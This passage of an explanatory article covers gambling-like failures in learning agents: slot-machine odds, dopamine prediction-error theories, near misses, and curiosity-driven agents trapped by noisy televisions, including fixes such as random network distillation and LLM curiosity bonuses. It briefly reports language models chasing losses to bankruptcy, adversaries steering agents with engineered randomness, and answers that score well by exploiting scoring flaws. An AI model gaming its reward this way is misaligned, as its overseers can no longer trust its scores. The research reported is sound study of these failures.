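# Gambling-like failures in reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

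## How unpredictable rewards can hold a learner

Gambling-like failures are behaviours in which an artificial agent keeps returning to something unpredictable, or stakes more and more on it, at the expense of its intended task. Researchers have found them in very different systems. Some agents programmed to explore out of curiosity stop in front of a "noisy television", a source of endless random images, and stay there. A standard learning rule can overvalue losing bets for a long time. Language models given money to bet have raised their stakes after losses and gone bankrupt. Some researchers borrow the word "addiction" from clinical psychology to describe such patterns of choices, but its use for software does not imply craving or experience.

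Most of the concepts for describing these cases come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, without being told the right one. After each action, the agent receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its estimate of what that action is worth. This description also loosely fits a rat in a laboratory box and a person at a slot machine, which is why researchers use the same equations in machine learning, neuroscience and the study of gambling.

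### One machine and three learners

Take a slot machine that wins on 30% of plays and pays out three times the stake, odds that Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, set for six language models. A player who puts in one dollar ends up two dollars ahead with probability 0.3 and one dollar behind with probability 0.7. The expected value of a play is the average of these results, weighted by their probabilities:

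0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.10

The machine costs the player an average of ten cents per dollar staked. A win (probability 0.3) lies 2.1 above the average of −0.10, and a loss (probability 0.7) lies 0.9 below it. The variance is the weighted average of these squared distances, 0.3 × 2.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 1.89. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.37, nearly fourteen times the expected loss, which makes the loss hard to notice. After 100 one-dollar plays, about 22% of players are still ahead, and it takes roughly 750 plays for the expected loss to reach twice the statistical uncertainty in a player's own average.

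A simple learner finds the expected value as follows. It holds an estimate V of what a play will bring. After each play it computes the prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what happened, and moves the estimate a small part of the way towards the result:

V ← V + α × (result − V)

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose V starts at zero and α is 0.1. A loss produces an error of −1 and lowers V to −0.10. A win on the next play produces an error of +2.1 and raises V to 0.11. If the learning rate shrinks as experience accumulates, V settles at −0.10.

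The prediction errors do not stop at that point. Every win still produces an error of +2.1 and every loss an error of −0.9, but they cancel out on average because 0.3 × 2.1 and 0.7 × 0.9 both equal 0.63. The remaining errors are irreducible noise, meaning randomness that learning cannot make predictable. In *Task Learnability Modulates Surprise but Not Valence Processing for Reinforcement Learning*, Wurm, Walentowska and colleagues note the oddity that prediction errors in gambling tasks cannot improve later decisions, which is their purpose.

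Three fully trained learners now face the machine. All have learned the odds, and they differ only in what counts as reward for them.

The money learner wants dollars. It compares −0.10 for playing with zero for walking away, and it stops.

The surprise learner's reward is the absolute size of its prediction error, so losses reward it as well as wins. A one-dollar play gives it an average reward of 0.3 × 2.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.26, and this average stays the same however long it plays. This is an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes for itself in addition to or instead of the task's reward. It can do harm even if the agent still values money. An agent that adds surprise to its winnings with a weight w expects −0.10 + 1.26w from each play, which is positive when w exceeds 0.08. An agent that values a unit of surprise at more than eight cents will therefore play until its money runs out.

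The progress learner is rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which its prediction error falls. Squared error is a convenient measure here because predicting the average minimises it. A learner that begins by expecting to break even has a mean squared error of 1.90 per play. Once it has learned the odds, its error is 1.89, which is the variance of the machine and the lowest it can reach. The machine can therefore provide only 0.01 units of progress in total. Losing money does not reduce the progress learner's reward, but it will leave the machine for anything else in its surroundings that it can still learn about.

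The surprise learner is the simplest example of a curiosity-driven agent, a reinforcement-learning agent whose intrinsic reward is based on novelty or prediction error. It is still playing after ten thousand spins, even though its estimate of the odds is as accurate as the money learner's. In people, too, continued gambling does not necessarily mean that they have misjudged the odds. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) starts from the fact that gamblers widely accept that "the house always wins" and gamble nonetheless. The question for human gambling research is what rewards besides money they get from it.

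### Variable schedules and dopamine

The oldest answer comes from the behaviourists. In 1957 Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner published a large study of how different rules for giving rewards shape an animal's behaviour. Under a variable-ratio schedule, a reward arrives after an unpredictable number of actions, as it does on a slot machine. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll says in Nautilus' *Addicted to Anticipation* that Skinner recognised the relevance to gambling from the start. Intermittent rewards produce persistent responding, and part of the reason is statistical. If a lever has paid on every press, a single failure shows that something has changed. On the machine that pays 30% of the time, a run of ten losses has a probability of nearly 3% even when nothing has changed, so a sensible learner will continue for some time after the machine has stopped paying. This explains why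 learners are slow to give up, but not why anyone plays a machine they know to be a losing one.

Zack, St. George and Clark (2020), in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*, propose that the uncertainty of rewards is itself what makes gambling addictive, and they collect experiments that hold the amount of reward constant and vary only its predictability. In a brain-imaging study by David Zald and others, healthy volunteers won either on every fourth trial or at random on one trial in four. The random schedule caused a measurable release of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to motivation, in the striatum, but the regular schedule did not. Rats that had worked for saccharin on a variable schedule later made riskier choices in a rodent gambling task than rats trained on a fixed one. In a study with human participants, people were more willing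 to repeat a task for a reward of either three or five points than for a certain five, although a learner that only maximized money would prefer the certain five. This effect appeared only when people repeated the task continuously and learned the result immediately after each round, as they do on a slot machine.

Dopamine matters to this argument because of its link with prediction error. The link runs through temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that updates its forecast from moment to moment instead of waiting for the final result. The error at each moment is

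δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward that has just arrived, V is the predicted value of a situation, and γ, a number no greater than one, discounts the future. A cue that promises a reward therefore causes a positive error when it appears, and the reward itself, now expected, causes none. Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern in recordings from the dopamine neurons of monkeys. At first the cells fired in a burst when fruit juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice, and if the juice failed to come they paused.

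Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), in *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, then tested what happens when the juice remains uncertain. Five pictures on a screen signalled probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and any juice came two seconds later. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, a later account of the experiment, adds that there were two macaques and that the drop of juice was always about 0.15 ml. It also reports that the animals licked more in anticipation as the probability rose, so they could evidently tell the pictures apart. The neurons' quick burst of firing varied with the probability, as the prediction-error theory requires. Their activity also climbed slowly during the two-second wait, most steeply at 50%, where the outcome was most uncertain.

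Fiorillo and colleagues suggested that such a climb, which in a casino would happen while the reels spin, might reinforce gambling more than the occasional win alone would. If they are right, the brain contains something close to the surprise learner's reward. The surprise learner's average error on a prize of fixed size also peaks when the chance of winning is one half.

*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* offers a rival reading that needs no uncertainty signal. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can rise a lot when a reward is better than expected but can fall only a little when it is worse. If a reward of size 1 arrives with probability p, its arrival causes an error of 1 − p and its absence an error of −p, and over many trials these average to zero. If the neurons register negative errors at only a fraction d of their true size, the average becomes p(1 − p)(1 −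 d), which is positive and largest at p = 0.5. During learning, these errors move back from the moment of reward into the waiting period. A researcher who averages over many trials will then see firing climb during the wait by an amount that depends on uncertainty, although no neuron signals uncertainty on any single trial.

Later work has not settled the matter. Zack and colleagues describe an experiment in which dopamine rose steadily as rats in a maze neared the food, regardless of how well they had learned the task, which suggests that the signal tracks proximity. But in a second experiment with the same procedure, the dopamine signal had a sustained component that scaled with the variance of the reward and stayed stable over learning. Far more evidence supports the claim that dopamine bursts reflect prediction error than the claim that a separate dopamine signal rewards uncertainty.

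### Why losses may fail to undo wins

If the sceptics are right that there is only prediction error, gambling is harder to explain than drug addiction. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled a drug as a surge of dopamine that learning cannot compensate for. However well the user predicts the drug, the error signal stays positive, so the estimated value of taking it rises with every dose and the model chooses it too often. A slot machine supplies no such surge, so its negative errors cancel its positive ones and V settles at −0.10. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as a behavioural addiction, objects that the model implies drugs have a power to create addiction that natural behaviours lack. It adds that tests of the model in humans have given equivocal results.

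Zack and colleagues try to close the gap with sensitisation, a lasting increase in the responsiveness of the dopamine system. On their account, a win under uncertainty is always a surprise, so the dopamine bursts never die out, and the stress of frequent disappointments makes the system still more reactive. Two findings give this some support. Rats with a history of variable rewards released more dopamine in response to amphetamine than rats with a history of fixed ones, and people with gambling disorder released more than healthy volunteers. The rat result is stronger because the experimenters assigned the schedules at random, whereas the human comparison doesn't show whether the gambling or the reactivity came first. However, the rat experiments used saccharin and amphetamine, so their results may not apply to casino gambling. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues more broadly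 that models in this tradition struggle to account for craving, which is a large part of the experience of addiction.

In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007), Redish and others proposed a different solution, which leaves the error signal unchanged but changes what it applies to. They started from an old problem for learning theory. When food stops following a lever press, a rat stops pressing, but the pressing can return very quickly, for instance when the rat goes back to the box where it first learned. The lever's old value must therefore have survived somewhere, whereas under the simple update rule it falls back to zero.

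The 2007 model therefore adds a second component to the value learner that sorts experience into situations. When expected rewards persistently fail to come, the model assigns the failures to a new situation instead of continuing to lower the value of the old one. This is often sensible, since a box with food and a box without food really are different situations. But it is a mistake with a slot machine, because the odds never change.

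Suppose a newcomer to the machine in the example wins four of the first five plays, as about 3% of players do, and is seven dollars ahead, an average of +1.40 per play. The next hundred plays go as expected and lose ten dollars. A learner that keeps a single running average is now down three dollars over 105 plays, or about −0.03 per play, and has reason to stop. A learner that keeps separate averages for a lucky machine and a cold one has +1.40 for the first and −0.10 for the second. The hundred later plays don't change the lucky average, so any hint that the luck is back, such as a new evening, a different machine or a single win, makes the learner expect +1.40 per play again.

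Redish and the others built this model for a different purpose, so applying it to gambling remains an extension. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of gambling in animals and robots, notes that many pathological gamblers began with a very large win or an unlikely run of wins, as the model would predict, but it also cites empirical doubts about how strong the "big win" effect is. The mechanism needs only an early impression that is much too good and a learner that explains away later losses, so it does not depend on one enormous jackpot.

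### Near misses and the appearance of progress

Some losses, such as near misses, do not feel like losses. In a near miss, the result comes close to a win, as when a reel stops one position away from the winning symbol. In a game of pure chance, this carries no information. Clark and colleagues measured the effects of near misses with a two-reel machine that had six symbols on each reel. The participant picked the symbol on some trials, and the computer picked it on others. The participant won 50 pence if the right-hand reel stopped on that symbol, which happened in one play out of six. The reel stopped one position away in two plays out of six and further away in the other three.

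Forty volunteers rated every play. When they had chosen the symbol themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than clear misses but reported a stronger wish to continue after them. When the computer had chosen, near misses did not strengthen the wish to continue. Most of the effect came from plays in which the symbol slid through the winning line and stopped just beyond it. In a second group of fifteen volunteers, who played inside a brain scanner, near misses activated the ventral striatum and the anterior insula more than clear misses did, and both regions also responded to actual wins. These samples are small, and ratings of the wish to continue may not match how long people would actually keep playing.

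*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* reviews research in which people who experienced near misses tended to report more wins than others did, and two samples of players rated near misses as closer to winning than to losing. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* reports that people have gambled for longer on simulated machines with near misses on around 30% of plays, though measurements of bodily arousal after near misses have been inconsistent.

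Clark and colleagues preferred to explain the effect of near misses in terms of skill. In target practice, a near miss is a sign of improvement, so it is useful for a learning system to give it some value. A near miss on a slot machine does not indicate improvement, but players can mistake it for such a sign, and are most likely to do so when they took some part in the play. Clark and colleagues also considered an explanation based on prediction error, in which the player begins to expect a win as the reel slows (a positive error) and then does not get it (a negative one). They judged this inadequate because it does not explain why an unpleasant disappointment should make anyone want to play more. It also does not explain why the results depended on who had picked the symbol, since the expectation and the disappointment were the same in either case.

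False progress also matters in a more recent theory, predictive processing, a framework in philosophy and neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch, either by revising its predictions or by acting to make them true. The philosophers Mark Miller, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld have applied it to addiction, and *The Entangled Predictive Brain* (Miller, 2018) contains an early version of the argument. On this account, the size of the prediction error matters less than how fast it shrinks compared with how fast the person expected it to shrink. Doing better than expected feels good and raises "precision", the person's confidence that a course of action will work. Someone who is hungry and finds the snack cupboard unexpectedly full will trust the cupboard more next time. An addictive drug produces the signal of doing well even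 when nothing is going well. The person grows more confident in drug-seeking and gradually stops seeing other worthwhile activities as possibilities. The philosophers conclude that the problem lies in the relation between a person and their environment, not in the brain alone.

A creature of this kind has much in common with the progress learner, which loses interest in slot machines. Miller's chapter concentrates on drugs and extends the account to gambling, shopping, exercise and several other activities. That step needs more argument than it gets, because a slot machine can't counterfeit progress chemically as a drug can. Near misses are an obvious candidate for how it might do so, as is the rhythm of the game, in which each spin creates a small uncertainty and resolves it a few seconds later. *Mastering uncertainty* similarly explains the pleasure of video games by the fact that players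 reduce uncertainty faster than they expected. Video games, however, usually contain something to get better at, whereas a slot machine player can resolve spin after spin without getting any better at predicting the next one. Whether the brain treats this as progress is an empirical question that the theory leaves open.

### Four terms from the clinic

Loss chasing is one of several terms from gambling research that recur in studies of artificial agents. It means continuing to bet, or betting a larger share of one's money, in response to a loss. Lee and colleagues list it among the diagnostic criteria for pathological gambling that they look for in language models. Zack and colleagues suspect that chasing in people may begin as a search for reward and turn into a search for relief from earlier losses. Only the betting behaviour, not these motives, applies to software.

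The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence an outcome that depends on chance. People bet more when they throw the dice themselves than when someone else does, and craps players throw harder when they want high numbers. Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels. The button doesn't change the odds, but researchers have linked it to mistaken beliefs about the game.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. After five losses in a row on the 30% machine, the chance of winning on the sixth play is still 30%. The house-money effect is the tendency to take larger risks with recent winnings, as if the money still belonged to the casino. A player who came with $100 and now has $140 may take risks with the extra $40 that they would never take with the original $100.

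Loss chasing is visible in the betting record. The other three are beliefs or habits of mental accounting, which investigators have to infer from the bets or from what the player says about them. This inference can be wrong, because a player who doubles the stake after four losses may think a win is due or may want the money back.

### Three questions for artificial agents

Artificial agents are easier to study in this respect because their designers usually know, or can find out, what the agents are learning from. The first step in any case is to identify the signal that draws the agent. Two agents can play the same slot machine with equal persistence, one because it overestimates its winnings and the other because it is rewarded for surprise. Correcting the overestimate will not stop the second agent from playing.

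Whether the pull fades with experience depends on its cause. An error in estimating the odds should shrink as results come in, although the learner may lose a lot of money first. The progress learner's interest also runs out, but the surprise learner's interest persists. So does the appeal of the lucky machine in the 2007 model, as long as losses are recorded separately from wins.

An adversary could also hold or steer an agent through engineered unpredictability, which is randomness added to the environment for that purpose. For some agents, this is very easy to produce. Suppose the player's expected loss on the machine stays at ten cents, but the machine pays out on only 1% of plays, at ninety times the stake. The surprise learner's reward rises from 1.26 to 1.78 per play at no extra cost to the owner. If the agent is rewarded for squared error instead, its reward rises from 1.89 to about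 80. A progress learner is harder to hold, because someone has to keep inventing things for it to learn, and a money learner will stay only for real winnings or a falsified reward signal. Gambling machine manufacturers already use unpredictability to hold human players by varying the size and timing of prizes, and the use of near misses on slot machines has led to legal cases.

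## Curiosity-driven agents and the noisy television

Engineers build relatives of the surprise learner on purpose, because in many tasks rewards are too rare for an ordinary reward learner to make progress. An agent that predicts no reward and receives none has no prediction error to learn from, so it keeps acting at random until it stumbles on a reward, which can take a very long time. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) discusses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys in a series of trap-filled rooms. An agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

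Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested curiosity-driven agents in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms based on the game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 only for reaching a vest, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm scored 0%, while the same algorithm with an added intrinsic reward for curiosity scored 100%. From 350 steps away, the standard algorithm failed again, and the version with the curiosity reward reached a perfect score in two of its three runs.

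### Paying an agent for its prediction errors

The added reward takes three steps to compute. First, a neural network called the encoder turns the current observation, usually an image, into a shorter list of numbers, its features. A second network, the forward model, then takes these features and the agent's chosen action and predicts the features of the next observation. After the agent has moved, the program encodes what the agent actually sees and pays it the squared distance between prediction and result:

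reward = ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

If the forward model predicts (0.5, 0.7) and the next observation has the features (0.9, 0.4), the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The program adds this to any reward from the task. It also trains the forward model on the same step, so the same move will earn less next time. The agent learns to make the error large, but the forward model learns to predict familiar places well, so the agent keeps leaving them.

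Curiosity works surprisingly well as a reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly without any task reward. In three quarters of the Atari games, one version of the curious agent collected more points than an agent acting at random, although it never saw the score during training. The agents also learned to avoid dying. Death carried no penalty, but it returned them to the start of the game, which the forward model already predicted well, so they earned little curiosity reward there. When curious agents controlled both paddles in the table-tennis game Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

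The idea and the knowledge of its main flaw both go back to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One makes the reward equal to the raw prediction error. The other rewards learning progress, measured as the fall in that error after one training step. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) gives both formulas, and *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the second as the first proposed solution to the noisy television problem. The television appears in a paper Schmidhuber wrote in 2010. Most later curiosity rewards still returned to the raw error. Pathak and colleagues explained in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

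### Why noise outlasts everything else

The flaw is easiest to see with a reward called surprisal. The forward model gives a probability p to whatever happens next, and the agent receives −ln p, measured in units called nats. An event the model considered certain is worth 0, an event with a probability of one half is worth 0.69, and rarer events are worth more. Suppose now that the model has become perfect, so that its probabilities are the true ones. The average reward for a step with possible outcomes i is then

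Σ pᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

which is the definition of entropy, the standard measure of how random something is. Training can bring the reward down to this level and no further.

If a television shows one of ten equally likely images at each step, each image has a probability of 0.1, and the agent receives −ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats, at every step forever. A corridor that always leads to the same view gives zero reward once the model has learned to predict that view with probability 1. On a first visit, the corridor may well give more reward than the television. If the untrained model gave the view a probability of one in a thousand, the agent receives 6.9 nats. But only the television's reward continues, so an agent can explore normally for a while and then settle in front of the screen once the rest of the maze has become familiar.

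Even with a task reward, an agent can collect more reward by watching the television than by reaching the goal. Suppose the designer multiplies surprise by 0.01 before adding it to a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Watching the television then adds 0.023 per step, so 44 steps of it give more reward than the goal. An agent that watched for a whole attempt of 2,100 steps would collect about 48. The surprise also grows with the number of images, reaching 6.9 nats per step for a thousand.

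In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared error, whose lower limit is the variance of the features rather than their entropy. The argument still holds, but the television's reward now depends on how far apart the encoder places the ten images. An encoder that gave all ten the same features would reduce the reward to zero.

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its task, or information hidden from the agent can have the same effect as a truly random source. A very long film that the forward model lacks the capacity to learn would hold the agent's attention as well as static does.

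### Features that leave out what the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues designed an encoder to remove such sources. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent that predicts pixels will stay curious about the leaves even though they don't matter to it. They divided everything that can change an observation into three groups: things the agent controls; things it doesn't control but that affect it, such as another driver's car; and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. Good features should cover the first two groups and ignore the third.

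Pathak and colleagues learned such features by training the encoder on a different problem, inverse dynamics. A network receives the features of two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. If the view shifts to the right, the agent probably turned left. The leaves carry no information about the action, so encoding them would not help the network predict it. The forward model predicts these features, and its errors become the reward.

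They tested this by replacing 40% of the agent's image with white noise in the version of the Doom maze where the agent starts 270 steps from the vest. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still reached a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. The result is clear, but the test used only one kind of noise, a fixed patch of the image that flickered regardless of what the agent did.

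### The maze with a remote control

In 2018 Burda and colleagues gave the agent control of the noise. They had not seen a noisy television effect in their experiments on games, so they built an environment to produce one, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms made with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

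The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They compared an encoder that used inverse-dynamics features with one that used random features, which come from a network that keeps its random starting values. Random features had done well in the games, partly because a fixed encoder gives the forward model a stable target.

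The television "drastically" slowed learning with both encoders. Burda and colleagues show the delay in learning curves but do not quantify it. Agents sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently if the experiment ran for long enough. By the entropy argument, the television's own reward would not have fallen in the meantime, so these agents are unlikely to have lost interest in it. More plausibly, they occasionally reached the goal anyway, and the task reward eventually outweighed the noise. That would also explain why agents only sometimes came to reach the goal consistently.

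Random features offer no protection against a television because they pass on whatever is on the screen. Inverse-dynamics training filters out the leaves, but it doesn't filter out a television that the agent controls with a remote. The inverse model has to distinguish changing the channel from doing nothing, and the only evidence is whether the picture changed. Because the encoder processes one observation at a time, a change can appear in the features only if different pictures have different features. The encoder therefore has to represent what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict those features, but the next picture is unpredictable.

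Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found the same kind of trap in much simpler grid worlds of four and six rooms. An agent rewarded for its squared prediction error explored them well until the researchers added a noise source that its actions could trigger. With the noise added, only an agent using the researchers' correction for noise still explored much of the grid.

### Random network distillation

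Burda and colleagues responded with a method that no longer asks the agent to predict what happens next. Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network has random values that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network sees the same observation and learns to reproduce that list. The reward is the predictor's remaining error:

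reward = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers in f(x) are arbitrary, but the error in predicting them can be used to measure how familiar an input is. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is large for a new kind of room and small for one the agent has visited often.

The paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and a training process that fails to find the best solution. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation removes the second, because f(x) is always the same for the same x. It can also remove the third, because the designer can give the predictor at least as much capacity as the target. The ten-image television should then stop attracting the agent, because the reward is close to zero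 once the predictor has learned the fixed output for each image.

The Atari results supported this reasoning. The researchers ran the games with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They compared random network distillation with a forward-model reward and kept the rest of the program the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forward model ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would take the agent into the other room, so the prediction error stayed high, as it would in front of a noisy television. The forward-model agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity and 8,152 for random network distillation. The average human score is 4,753. In Gravitar, however, the three agents finished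 fairly close together.

Once the better agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the predictor's error high. On their explanation, what looks like thrill-seeking is an attraction to rare situations, and it should weaken with practice.

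### Where distillation still fails

Random network distillation gives the predictor a deterministic target for each observation, but the observations themselves can still be random. If a television shows only ten images, they eventually become familiar. White noise produces a new image every time, since even a screen of 200 black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible images, about 10⁶⁰. Every image looks new until the predictor learns to imitate the target on static in general.

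Bhaskara and Wang tested this in 2026 on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent moved from cell to cell while a separate model learned to predict the patterns. They tried two versions of random network distillation, one that received the pattern and one that received only the agent's position. The table gives averages over five runs of 35,000 steps.

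| Reward that guides the agent | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent in the learnable half | Final prediction error in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |

A completely untrained model would also have an error of 7.11, so the agent rewarded for prediction error taught its model nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Random network distillation did almost as badly when it received the noisy pattern. When it received only the position, every cell became familiar after a few visits and the noise no longer trapped the agent, but the agent still spent nearly half its time among the random cells. This version also requires the designer to know in advance which part of the observation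 is free of noise. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random movement did well partly because of the layout. The agent started on the border between the halves and there were no walls, so it could reach the learnable cells by wandering, which would not be enough in a complicated maze.

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested random network distillation against noise that the agent could not influence. The agent moved through a maze of four rooms, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. In the bottom left room, the observation included an extra number that the program drew at random between 0 and 11 at every step. Everywhere else this number was zero.

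The study mainly examined a goal-conditioned agent, which receives a description of one goal and no curiosity reward, so it gets no reward for encountering randomness. It learns a representation of each place from which places tend to follow which, and it heads for places whose representations resemble that of the goal. At first nearly every place's representation does, but places on paths that fail to reach the goal gradually lose the resemblance, and the agent moves on to others.

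Without the noise, the goal-conditioned agent succeeded in 98% of attempts and the agent with random network distillation in 90%. With the noise, success fell by about 8% for the goal-conditioned agent, to roughly 90%, and by about 11% for the other, to roughly 80%. This small difference alone would be weak evidence that distillation is more vulnerable. The agents differed more clearly in how long they stayed in the television room. The agent with random network distillation spent two to four times as long there as the goal-conditioned agent, and continued to do so after it had found the goal.

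This persistence is surprising, because a single number between 0 and 11 is far simpler than a screen of static. A predictor should eventually become familiar with every value, but the room remained attractive throughout the experiment's 300,000 steps. Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the maze into cells and counted how many each agent visited, treating different values of the random number as different cells. The agent with distillation covered 91% of them and the goal-conditioned agent 36%. Most of these cells exist only because of the noise, and an agent can visit them by standing still in the television room.

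Part of the difference may come from a general preference for novelty rather than for noise. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the random number with an extra dimension that the agent could move through freely but that didn't help it reach the goal. The agent with distillation again explored more of the space, 65% against 40%. The researchers tested only one balance between the two rewards, with the goal weighted twice as heavily as curiosity. A smaller curiosity reward might have reduced the time spent in the television room. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

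### Curiosity rewards for language models

Language models trained to reason with reinforcement learning face the same shortage of rewards as an agent in a maze. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a model may write a long chain of reasoning and receive a reward based only on whether the final answer is correct. Researchers have therefore begun to add curiosity rewards to this training too.

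In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) give a language model a bonus for answers that are surprising by the model's own probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability p to each possible token. The bonus is the average of −ln p over the tokens in the answer. Correct answers are therefore rewarded more when the model gave their tokens low probabilities, and wrong answers are penalized more when it gave their tokens high probabilities.

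The formula is the same as the surprisal reward's, so the entropy argument applies here too. Averaged over the answers a model writes, the bonus equals the entropy of the model's own choices. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would earn 2.3 nats per token, whether or not the text made sense. The agent in the maze could only switch the television on, but a language model can raise its reward by making its own choices more random.

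Dai and colleagues warned that an unrestricted bonus could encourage improbable answers of low quality. They capped the bonus at a fixed fraction of the reward for correctness, so that it could never turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a gain, and reduced its weight during training. On four mathematics benchmarks, a model with four billion parameters averaged 48.2% after ordinary training and 50.6% with a bonus that stayed strong early on and then dropped abruptly. The gain was about 2.5 points on the two hardest benchmarks, which were taken from a US mathematics competition. A bonus of constant weight left the average at 48.2%, and the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating instead of settling down. This comparison varied only the weight, so it doesn't show what would happen without the cap, but it suggests that this form of curiosity has to be switched off from outside.

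A second bonus in the same study did fade by itself. It rewards disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer is going, and the disagreement shrank as the model saw more examples.

Other projects have run into related problems or measured novelty differently. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty to its curiosity reward to keep a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating it. *ExTra* (2026) measures how far apart the meanings of different answers are, instead of using prediction error. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) is closer to random network distillation. A small network predicts the language model's internal representation of the text so far, and where its predictions are wrong, the method steers the model towards less familiar continuations.

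In all these methods, the novelty is in text the model has written itself. A noisy television in the original sense would require rewarding a model for failing to predict its surroundings, such as the output of a tool or a web page. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses prediction error for the opposite purpose. When choosing among several answers from a language model, it counts a large error against an answer, because unfamiliar answers are more likely to have earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

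## Curiosity rewards designed to ignore noise

A curious agent's prediction error comes partly from epistemic uncertainty, which more experience would remove, and partly from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. On the slot machine, almost all of a new agent's error is aleatoric. The agent observes only the total error, so every fix needs an indirect way to separate the two parts.

### Paying for the fall in error

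The oldest repair is Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991, a reward for learning progress. In the form that *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives, the forward model trains on an observation, and the agent earns the resulting increase in that observation's log-probability:

reward = ln p(after training) − ln p(before training)

If the model gave a corridor's view a probability of 0.001 before training and 0.5 afterwards, the agent receives a reward of ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. Later visits can add at most 0.69 nats in total, because a probability cannot exceed 1. At the ten-image television, a model that has learned the odds gives each image a probability of 0.1 both before and after training, so the agent receives no reward.

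A model that never stops adjusting falls slightly short of this ideal. Suppose each training step moves the probabilities 1% of the way towards the image just seen. That image's probability then rises from 0.1 to 0.109, and the agent receives a reward of about 0.09 nats, although the next image will undo the gain. The agent keeps receiving this small reward for as long as it watches the television. Averaging over many observations reduces the problem. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used this approach in 2007 in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) describes the method as dividing the agent's possible situations into regions and measuring how fast the prediction error is falling in each one.

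Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of compression. In the version that *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) summarises, the agent's reward is proportional to how fast it compresses its record of past observations as it finds regularities. A thousand identical views of a corridor can be stored as one view and a count, but a thousand screens of static cannot be compressed, so they earn the agent no reward.

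Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces, brings learning progress to image-based environments with two networks. The first is an ordinary forward model. The second, the error model, learns to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the difference:

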